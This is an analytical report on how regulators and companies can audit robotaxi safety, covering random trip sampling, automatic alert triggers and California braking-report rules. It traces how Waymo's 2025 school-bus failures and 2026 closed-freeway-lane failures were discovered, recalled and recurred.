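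Insurance claims are a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in that research too, but a claim usually starts with someone seeking compensation, so the company has less control over what enters the data.

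Another objection is that robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS analysis, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared 167 driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driver crashes. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit unless empty robotaxis add to traffic, but it isn't evidence of how well the ADS drives.

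The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is the right benchmark for asking whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads, but it is a low standard for a professional service. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes the safety researcher Phil Koopman's alternative, a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. This standard is closer to what a passenger might reasonably expect, but nobody has records of how many miles such drivers travel or how often they crash.

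Taxi and ride-hail drivers would make a more practical comparison. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller rejects the claim, noting that the January 2025 crash in San Francisco makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the uncertainty interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 from chance alone, before allowing for differences between the cities. The claim is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo is more dangerous.

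The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets is strong, because studies with different methods agree. The size of the reduction is less certain. The results do not apply to other companies, or to freeways, which all these Waymo comparisons exclude. They also miss dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents that led to its November 2026 freeway ban involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate.

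### Software that changes during the audit

A 60-week audit assumes that the fleet stays the same for 60 weeks. If the company updates its software every four weeks (an assumed interval), the regulator reviews only 20,000 trips with each version. It then has an 18% chance of finding a failure that affects one trip in 100,000. If it finds no failures, there could still be up to 75 a week, by the rule of three.

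The regulator could combine results from several software versions, but only if it has reason to think that the updates between them did not affect the behaviour it is measuring. An update meant to improve driving near roadworks could also change how vehicles behave near a stopped bus. Counting only trips made since the latest update avoids this assumption but discards useful evidence. A reasonable compromise is to give older results less weight and review extra trips right after each update, concentrating on the situations in which the company meant to change the vehicles' behaviour.

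New cities and road types cause the same difficulty. Waymo's millions of miles on city streets could not show how its vehicles would handle closed lanes on a freeway.

### Failures that happen together

Vehicles in a fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the incidents behind the freeway ban, three Waymo vehicles entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Los Angeles Times. A regulator learns little more about the fleet's other trips from these three failures than it would from one of them.

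If the regulator draws trips at random from a complete weekly list, clustering of failures does not change its chance of catching one of that week's five failures, but it does make later weeks harder to predict. A fleet could pass audits for months and then fail hundreds of times in one evening, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. The rule of three does not account for such surges, because it applies only when failures occur independently and at a steady rate.

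A sample also provides less information if the regulator saves effort by reviewing many trips from a few vehicles. NHTSA handles a similar problem in its survey of seat-belt use by dividing the number of observations by a "design effect" to get an effective sample size. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 trips from each of 100 robotaxis, and results from the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 5,000 trips provide only as much information as about 850 independent ones. The regulator would learn more from the same number of trips by spreading them across vehicles, places and days.

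### The list from which trips are drawn

A regulator can choose trips at random only if it has a list of them, and the company keeps that list. The regulator cannot select a trip that is missing from the list, however carefully it draws the sample.

A company's list of trips can be incomplete even if the company is honest. If it contains only passenger trips, it leaves out the driving between them, which makes up almost half of Waymo's miles in California. It might also omit trips the company cancelled after a vehicle got stuck, which are more likely than average to contain a failure. The regulator could avoid both gaps by sampling short periods of vehicle operation instead of passenger trips.

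Recordings can also be missing. If vehicles overwrite their detailed data within hours or days, the regulator must select trips quickly and order the company to keep the recordings. It should count missing recordings as a separate category of result rather than replace those trips with others, because a company could otherwise improve its score by losing the worst recordings. These steps don't test whether the company listed its trips honestly.

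The main US reporting rules do not include a random audit of this kind. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists the reports the state planned to require under its new rules, and none is a random sample of trips. NHTSA's standing order covers only crashes.

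## Which automatic alerts can replace constant watching?

A random sample covers every kind of trip but finds rare failures slowly. With automatic alerts, software checks all of a fleet's driving against fixed rules, and people review only the moments it flags. People then have much less to watch, but the alerts catch only failures that somebody has anticipated and that show up in the data.

### From sensor reading to action

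Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard on a 40 mph road. If its speed readings set off a trigger, the vehicle saves the recordings from just before and after and sends the company a summary. The company's software ranks the alert against others, for example by how hard the vehicle braked and whether a pedestrian was near. An analyst watches the highest-ranked clips and passes real faults to engineers, who may change the driving software. If a fault is urgent, the company can restrict the fleet the same day.

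The length of the stored clip affects what the analyst can find out. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a separate recorder in a test vehicle must capture at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. Thirty seconds is usually enough to explain an impact. But a vehicle at 60 mph travels only half a mile in that time, and the first warning sign for freeway roadworks may be a mile ahead of them, so a 30-second clip may not include it.

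### The main kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What sets it off | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A sudden jolt or the sound of a collision | A slow, light contact with a bicycle |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a set rate | Passing a hazard without braking |
| Near miss | Very little time or space between the vehicle and another road user | A close pass by someone the ADS did not detect |
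| Traffic-rule breach | Driving that conflicts with a mapped rule or a detected signal | Breaking a temporary rule that is not on the map |
| Immobilisation | No movement in a traffic lane for a set time | Blocking an ambulance and moving off just before the time limit |
| Leaving the operational design domain | A place, road type or weather outside the approved limits | Driving into fog that the ADS has not recognised |
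| The ADS's own uncertainty | Low confidence, or classifications that keep changing | A mistake made with high confidence |

Triggers for impacts, hard braking and immobilisation depend mainly on the vehicle's own motion, which its sensors can measure even when the ADS has misidentified what is around it. The other triggers usually depend on what the ADS has recognised. An uncertainty trigger could have marked the moments before Uber's fatal crash in 2018, because the system kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed.

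Motion data record a force but not its cause. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) used accelerometer readings from over 700,000 connected cars to identify harsh manoeuvres, near misses and collisions, but the cars supplied no video or sound to confirm what had happened. The dataset also excluded the top 1% of events by force, because some might have come from faulty devices. That exclusion is reasonable for mapping risky roads, but a robotaxi company that did the same could remove its worst crashes from the data.

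### Measuring a near miss

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by how fast it is closing. If a robotaxi is 20 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is two seconds. A company might store every event in which the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

Two vehicles with the same time to collision can be in very different danger. A vehicle 2 metres from a wall and closing at 1 metre a second has two seconds left, and so does one 60 metres from stationary traffic and closing at 30 metres a second. Braking at 5 m/s², the first would stop within 10 centimetres, but the second would need 90 metres and would crash. Time to collision can also miss tailgating, because a robotaxi 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed is not closing the gap.

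Post-encroachment time is better suited to crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears the middle of a junction and a robotaxi reaches the same spot 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. A robotaxi travelling at a steady 10 metres a second would have been 8 metres away when the cyclist got clear. Post-encroachment time is measured from what happened, while time to collision is a forecast that assumes neither party changes speed.

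Both measures require something to have detected the other road user. A roadside camera can provide them without relying on the vehicle, but only where a city has installed one.

### How well near misses predict crashes

Researchers have counted near misses for decades because crashes are too rare to study quickly. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested hard braking as a substitute. The team, mostly from Google, compared braking data from cars using Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. In one month, they observed hard braking on 18 times as many segments as had reported crashes.

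Segments with more hard braking per mile also had higher crash rates in both states, after the researchers allowed for factors such as road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The effect was much larger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate goes with a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. With so many segments, even an effect that small can be statistically significant.

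Extremely high hard-braking rates can point to dangerous places. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had over 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the average for California's freeways. However, Li and colleagues' claim that hard braking is a reliable proxy for crash risk seems too strong for the state.

*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study that found a strong correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The link was clearest for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, where drivers would not normally need to brake hard for a red light. But with only eight junctions, one unusual site could change the result considerably.

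These findings are about places and human drivers, so they do not show that a robotaxi fleet with twice as much hard braking will have more crashes. Li and colleagues describe two conditions that other researchers proposed for using near-crashes in studies of driver distraction: near-crashes should have similar causes to crashes, and the two should rise and fall together. Robotaxis may not meet the first condition, because a person often brakes hard after noticing a hazard late, whereas an ADS may brake hard for an object that does not exist. An operator would have to test the link between hard braking and crashes on its own fleet, and again after major software changes.

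### California's braking rule

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains a public example of a precise trigger. A company must report any braking by the automated driving system that reduces speed by at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, so a vehicle has to brake slightly harder or for longer to meet the speed condition.

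| Event | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| A test vehicle on a 45 mph road slows from 20 to 14 m/s in one second, with nothing ahead | Yes |
| A test vehicle on a 40 mph road brakes at 4.5 m/s² until it stops, four seconds later | No, the braking is too gentle |
| A test vehicle makes an emergency stop for a child on a 25 mph street | No, the speed limit is too low |
| A test vehicle drives through a closed freeway lane at a steady 60 mph | No, it has not braked |
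| A vehicle brakes as in the first row, but on a commercial trip under a deployment permit | No, the rule covers only testing permits |

This last limit applies only to the braking reports. The California State Assembly paper notes that companies must file the DMV's other new reports under both kinds of permit.

The report contains enough information to separate some necessary braking from unnecessary braking. The company must state the distance to the object that triggered the braking and the closing speed, so the DMV can calculate the time to collision. If the object was 12 metres away and the closing speed was 10 m/s, the vehicle was 1.2 seconds from a collision and had good reason to brake. If the object was 60 metres away and the closing speed was 5 m/s, the vehicle had 12 seconds to react, and the DMV should ask why it braked so hard.

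The company must also give the type of object the ADS perceived, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. A cluster of "no recognized object" reports at one place could reveal a fault. But if the ADS mistakes steam for a car, the report will list a car. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, manufacturers objected that identifying the target object would require labour-intensive manual review, so the DMV asked for information that software could supply. This reduces the work of reporting, but it also means nobody has to check whether the object was real.

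California's DMV first proposed requiring reports of braking above 0.5 g with a 7 mph drop in one second on all public roads. It cited research on human drivers in which 0.47 g was the best threshold for identifying problematic drivers. After receiving comments, the DMV limited the rule to faster roads, where it considered unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. It also wanted to avoid large numbers of reports about harmless or responsible braking, which could mislead the public.

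That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion removes many of the streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians. The report also omits the distance to the vehicle behind, which the DMV would need to judge the risk of a rear-end crash.

Companies file these reports monthly, by the 30th of the following month, so a report of a braking event on 1 September may not reach the DMV until 30 October. The DMV can use the data to find patterns, but not to stop a dangerous vehicle on the day of the event.

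### Five failures and 500 false alerts

Suppose a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week and five of them contain a serious failure. A trigger that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other trips will produce, on average, 4.5 true alerts and about 500 false ones a week. Only about one alert in 112 is real, despite the low error rate, because failures are so rare.

This workload is manageable. An analyst spending three minutes per clip could review all the alerts in about 25 hours. Watching every trip, at 20 minutes each, would take almost 167,000 hours. The workload grows much larger if the company makes this trigger more sensitive or runs dozens of triggers. The table uses assumed error rates to show the trade-off.

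| Method | Real failures that reach an analyst | False alerts | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger (90% sensitivity, 0.1% false alerts) | 4.5 | 500 | 25 hours |
| Looser threshold (98%, 1%) | 4.9 | 5,000 | 250 hours |
| Stricter threshold (60%, 0.01%) | 3 | 50 | Under 3 hours |
| Original trigger, then a second software check | 4 | 50 | Under 3 hours |

Here the looser threshold takes 225 extra hours to find an average of 0.4 more failures a week. That may be worthwhile for a failure that could kill someone, but not for a vehicle that stops slightly crooked.

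In the last row, slower and more accurate software examines each alert and keeps 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alerts. The company misses about one more real failure every two weeks, but its workload falls by 90%. In practice, the second check may do worse than its test results suggest, because the only ordinary trips it receives are those that looked dangerous enough to set off the first trigger.

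Grouping alerts by cause can save further work. If 300 of the 500 false alerts come from 12 places where a steep ramp or a shiny sign sets off the trigger, an analyst can review a few clips from each place instead of all 300. The company should not turn off alerts from those places altogether, because a real failure could happen there too.

Grouping also helps a company recognise a single large problem, such as a power cut that prompts hundreds of requests about failed traffic lights. On the DMV's immobilisation form, companies report whether several of their vehicles blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other. During a blackout, vehicles might stall one by one at separate junctions, so the DMV would also need to group the reports by time.

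### Errors that leave no alert

These calculations assume that 90% of failures set off the trigger, but the figure may be close to zero for errors the ADS does not detect. Suppose an ADS approaches a closed freeway lane and does not recognise the cones. It keeps a steady speed and a smooth course, so it does not set off the impact or braking triggers. It has detected nothing close by, so it calculates no near miss. Its map shows the lane as open and inside the operational design domain. Its confidence level is high, so it does not request help from a remote assistant.

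The log of this trip could look better than that of a vehicle that recognised the cones late and braked hard. A company that ranked the two trips by their alerts would investigate the safer one. Waymo's closed-lane incidents of 2026 show that failing to recognise roadworks is a practical problem. Loosening the existing alert thresholds would not help much, because the log contains no unusual values to detect. The company needs a second source of information about the road.

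Review software can use later images to check what the automated driving system (ADS) detected earlier. For example, it can identify a cone in images taken close to it, trace the cone back through the recording, and compare the result with what the ADS listed at the time. Any disagreement becomes a new trigger for an alert.

Suppose the review software misses 5% of all lane closures. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the ADS, it will find 95 of every 100 closures the ADS missed. If both systems were trained on the same data, the review software might find only 50. The company should test the review software on closures the ADS missed, because its score on all closures could be misleading.

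A company can check its vehicles' positions against lists of roadworks and closures without storing any video. Road authorities publish these lists, and the US Department of Transportation supports a common format for them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. The check works even if the automated driving system (ADS) did not detect the closure, but its accuracy depends on the list. If a crew reopens a lane an hour early, every vehicle that uses it may produce a false alert. When police close a lane after a crash, the check may miss vehicles that enter it until someone updates the list. The company also cannot tell whether a vehicle used a closed lane if the entry names only the road.

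A company could also give the closure list to its vehicles, which would prevent some errors. But the list would no longer be an independent check, because any closure missing from it would be missing from both the vehicle's map and the later comparison. Traffic data from other cars could fill part of this gap. If robotaxis keep using a lane that all other drivers have stopped using, someone should look at the images.

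### Searching the recordings with language models

Companies have traditionally searched their recordings with hand-written rules, such as "find every vehicle that crossed a solid line". *SMc2f* (2026) describes a rapid shift to searches in ordinary language. An analyst might type "driving beside cones with a worker in the lane" and get a list of matching moments, including some recorded before anyone knew this situation was a problem.

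Some of these tools still rely on the vehicle's own record of the scene. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a request into a program that searches the recorded paths of vehicles and pedestrians. Because these paths can be missing, broken, or mixed up between objects, AutoMine adds a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, for requests that the paths alone cannot answer. An auditor looking for undetected errors needs this visual search because an object the ADS missed has no recorded path.

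*Semantic-Drive* (2025) uses vision-language models to search video logs for rare scenes, such as construction zones with conflicting lane markings. But *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare objects in driving images, identifies very small or distant objects, such as road debris, animals and rare traffic signs, as particularly hard to retrieve. An automated driving system could miss these objects too.

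*VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well vision-language models recognise danger. The Nvidia team cut dashcam videos from human-driven cars into clips of four to six seconds and asked models to label each clip as normal driving, a near-collision or a collision. The test set had 66 clips of each kind. Without special training, the two models in the main comparison recognised none of the collisions. After training on labelled driving clips, NVILA found 46 of the 66 and the other model found 36.

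NVILA was more useful as an alarm than its collision score suggests, because it labelled most of the collisions it missed as near-collisions. The published figures imply that it marked 127 of the 132 dangerous clips as collisions or near-collisions, and raised false alarms on two of the 66 normal clips.

Two false alarms in 66 normal clips would still be far too many for a whole fleet. If a fleet makes 500,000 trips a week and each lasts 20 minutes, the trips contain 120 million five-second clips. At NVILA's rate, they would produce about 3.6 million false alerts a week. The true rate is very uncertain because the test included only 66 normal clips, but even a rate of 0.4% would mean 480,000 false alerts a week. To keep false alerts down to 500 a week, the model could wrongly flag only one in every 240,000 normal clips. It would be much more practical to use the model to check clips already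 selected by a trigger that needs less computing, although it could not then find errors that the trigger had missed.

Bhat and colleagues also found that the models needed video with a high frame rate. Accuracy fell from 76% at 30 frames a second to 41% at one frame a second, because the decisive moment often lasted less than half a second. A company that saves money by storing one frame a second could lose most near-collisions, although a closed lane should stay visible for longer. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering lowered its accuracy from 77% to 63%, so an analyst should not treat a fluent explanation as evidence.

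The models in this test were fairly small, and the best general models of late 2026 may do much better. The researchers left traffic violations, such as running a red light, for future work, so the results do not show whether a model that recognises collisions can also recognise a robotaxi driving smoothly in a lane it should not be using.

### Who should set the triggers?

Airlines have used automatic triggers for decades. After a flight, software checks the recorded speed, height and control movements for events such as an unstable approach or a hard landing, and analysts review the results. International standards require airlines to do this for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes. In the United States this monitoring is voluntary, and the aviation authority generally does not use the data to punish participants, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

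Automatic alerts suit flights better than city driving. An aircraft is supposed to approach a runway within narrow limits of speed and height, so software can recognise a bad approach without knowing what the pilots saw. A robotaxi has no standard path past a double-parked van. But robotaxi companies could copy the practice of keeping a compact record of every trip. Then, when someone discovers a new kind of failure, the company can write a trigger for it and search months of earlier trips.

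A robotaxi company knows its own system best and can change a trigger within days, while California took about a year to turn its formal braking proposal into a final rule. But a company that sets all its own triggers can also choose which failures it never has to explain. It might raise a threshold to reduce false alerts, then accurately report fewer incidents even though its driving has not improved.

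If the reporting threshold is fixed and public, a company could also avoid reports by tuning its vehicles to brake at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5.1, which wouldn't make anyone safer. In an emergency, gentler braking could cause a crash. The DMV could discourage this by requiring companies to report the number of braking events in several bands of deceleration, starting at perhaps 3 m/s². It could then see whether an unusual number of events fell just below 5 m/s².

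The best arrangement is probably for the regulator to set a short list of common triggers for every operator, including on commercial trips, and for each company to add a longer list of its own. The common triggers should rely where possible on the vehicle's motion and on outside records, because these do not depend on what the ADS recognised. Companies should tell the regulator whenever they change their own triggers, so that it can tell whether a drop in alerts comes from safer driving or less sensitive triggers. The regulator would still need random samples of trips that set off no alert, because it cannot tell from alert counts how many failures the triggers missed.

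## How were the failures of 2025 and 2026 discovered?

Waymo vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses in 2025 and drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Both errors can happen without a crash, a hard brake or anything else that triggers an automatic alert. Outsiders helped expose both problems, and both recurred after Waymo tried to fix them.

### School buses: from a television clip to a recall

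On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that the local station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo vehicle driving round a school bus that month.

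NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a single media report. Its file listed no complaints from the public and no reports from the manufacturer. But Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District, in Texas, to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo vehicle. By late October the district had found a dozen violations, and it contacted Waymo and asked for $2,100 in fines, as Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) reported. The district later counted 19 violations from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November, according to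 FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Waymo was also investigating. According to its recall report to NHTSA, the ADS is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, a vehicle waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

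Waymo's engineers identified this fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. The recall report gives no exact date, so it is unclear whether they found it before or after NHTSA opened its inquiry. The company's own monitoring picked up the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, which also happened on 22 September. This may not be the Atlanta case, because the vehicle in Waymo's account slowed to 5 mph and then carried on, whereas NHTSA describes the Atlanta vehicle as stopping.

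On 30 October Waymo decided to release an urgent software update, which it installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It told the school district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025) replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. In one, a vehicle drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating at the times when school buses run.

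Waymo had reassured the district too early. But those five violations do not prove the update failed, because they all happened by 14 November, before the last vehicles received it.

On 24 November, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defects investigation, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Her email is in NHTSA's public file (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board chose a recall eight days later. The company announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). All 3,067 vehicles already had the update when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, so the filing did not change how they drove, but it gave NHTSA a stated defect and remedy to test.

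Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September. Austin alone had sent 19 notices, so at least seven were not among the 12. The district also said some Waymo vehicles had not stopped at all before approaching a bus, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The recall covered vehicles that were stopped or stopping and then set off too soon. A vehicle that never slowed down may have had a different fault that the update might not have fixed.

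### Did the update work?

Austin's cameras soon recorded more violations. *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (The Independent, 2026) reports a total of at least 22, the latest on 19 December, with children visible in seven of the videos. The count had reached 23 when the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

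NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January. At about 7:55 am, the Waymo vehicle, which was empty, met the bus coming the other way on an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane on its own side of the road.

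The ADS sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Nobody crashed. The August fault does not explain this pass, because the ADS had stopped and requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer.

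On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall remedy works. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy. The agency has not made the total number of incidents public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

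Without a total, the number of violations after the remedy is uncertain. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, at least 20 must have followed the remedy to make up a majority. Austin had recorded only four more by late January, so the rest must have happened later or elsewhere, or come from Waymo's own records.

Even so, the rate of violations may have fallen. Austin's early count covers about 13 weeks of school, while the period after the update could include about 35 weeks. If NHTSA had found equal numbers before and after, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than 60%, and the rate per vehicle would have dropped further because Waymo's fleet was growing. More people were also looking for violations after the first inquiry, so they probably missed fewer.

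NHTSA could settle the question by dividing violations by encounters. On 3 December, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Waymo says it has significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This is good evidence of progress, particularly if Austin's cameras have kept running. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a vehicle can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect did not lead to a citation.

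Waymo told The Independent that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and that it was committed to outperforming human drivers around school buses. The crash figure does not measure how often the vehicles stop for a bus, since none of the events behind the recall involved a collision. Before choosing a recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall report omits the rates.

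Human drivers often break this law. Five did so in front of the same bus on 12 January, and the district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes, presumably per year. Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so Waymo needs to show a lower rate of illegal passes per encounter, which it may well have.

### Closed freeway lanes: three rounds of failures

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). On 11 April 2026, one of its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about these events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its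 vehicles identified and responded to closures.

Those changes did not prevent the next failure, on 18 May, when seven vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. CBS News reported that police also chased the vehicle carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée that month, and that it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it could find and deal with the causes. It decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it with NHTSA on 17 June, saying it would provide details of the remedy later. According to an amended report dated 2 July, software updates began on 16 June and reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

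The third round of failures began in October. Waymo's November recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The DMV's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, and the department announced it six days later. Its statement cited the three vehicles that entered a construction closure on Route 101, near Burlingame, and the vehicle that tried to pass a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. Video of an officer swerving in front of that vehicle to slow it down spread widely online.

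The Burlingame episode more likely happened on 9 November than on 5 November, the date Potter gives. The three incidents that Waymo listed for 9 November match the three vehicles near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, also placed the episode in the previous week, which began on 9 November. The date of the traffic break is less certain. Potter dates it to 6 November, while KQED places it in the same week as the Burlingame episode.

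If the Burlingame vehicles account for the three incidents on 9 November, the DMV's statement left out seven or eight of the 11 incidents in the recall, depending on whether Waymo counted the traffic break as a closed-lane incident. Between 1 October and 6 November, the fleet had a closed-lane incident about every five days, yet Waymo did not withdraw from freeways until the DMV had acted. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Several failures on one night are easier to recognise as a pattern than the same number spread over a month, and in May Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of seven entries.

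On 19 November Waymo filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the software, so the interim remedy was to keep its vehicles off freeways.

### From first event to remedy

| Step | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's recall report | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 |
| First known outside notice | Television video, September 2025 | Passengers and police, May 2026 |
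| Waymo restricts driving | Refused | After 20 April, and again on 19 May 2026 |
| First formal action by a regulator | NHTSA inquiry, 17 October 2025 | DMV order, 11 November 2026, after earlier restrictions |
| Software update complete | 17 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Recall filed | 10 December 2025 | 17 June 2026 |
| Failures recur | By 19 December 2025 | From October 2026 |
| Response to the recurrence | NTSB investigation, 23 January 2026; NHTSA query, 6 November 2026 | DMV order, 11 November 2026; new recall, 19 November 2026 |

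Waymo took 56 days from the first event in its report to update the whole fleet for school buses, and 79 days for freeway construction zones. A restriction on driving can take effect much sooner, because nobody has to find the cause first. Keeping vehicles off freeways is easier than keeping them away from school buses, which use ordinary streets all over a city.

Austin's proposal that Waymo stop operating at school-bus times would still have helped. The district was recording about 1.5 violations a week, so if Waymo had stopped at those times once NHTSA opened its inquiry, it might have avoided about seven violations before the update was complete. But Waymo would have had to cancel thousands of trips at busy times of day, and some of those passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes.

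The two authorities responded to the recurrences at very different speeds. The DMV restricted Waymo two days after the Burlingame entries, if 9 November is the right date. NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after Waymo finished the school-bus update, although its original inquiry had stayed open in the meantime.

Early notice does not guarantee an early remedy either. Waymo's other November recall, about responding to traffic directed by hand, stems from a crash on 8 May 2026. Waymo began updating its vehicles in mid-September, finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, 195 days after the crash. AutoSpies attributes part of the wait for the recall to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle officers' signals.

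### What outside witnesses added

The Atlanta video led to the federal inquiry and Austin's review. Austin already had recordings of violations, but nobody had searched them for robotaxis. A bus driver watching children get on and off has little reason to notice that a passing car has nobody at the wheel.

After that, the stop-arm cameras gave the district a count that did not depend on Waymo's software. They recorded in much the same way before and after the update, so the district could challenge Waymo's assurance within 15 days.

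The cameras also recorded what the bus was doing. Waymo's records of the 12 January case would include a remote assistant's answer that the bus had no active signals. An analyst who relied on that answer could have classed the pass as legal, but the video from the bus showed that the answer was wrong.

Investigators still need the company's logs to tell whether the ADS had determined that it was in the way or a remote assistant had misled it. Outsiders also tend to see one vehicle at a time, so the people who filmed the traffic break could not have known that other vehicles had entered closed lanes over the previous weeks.

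### Places and hours without witnesses

Every Austin school bus carries several cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In a district without cameras, the same vehicles could have made the same errors and left the authorities with no evidence. Austin also had a reason to review its recordings because it could fine each vehicle's owner, at about $175 each for the first dozen violations.

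Freeway roadworks have no similar system. The known witnesses to Waymo's entries were passengers and police officers who happened to be there. Many robotaxis travel without passengers, and road crews often work at night, when few other drivers are around. Construction workers may see a vehicle enter a closed lane but not know whom to tell.

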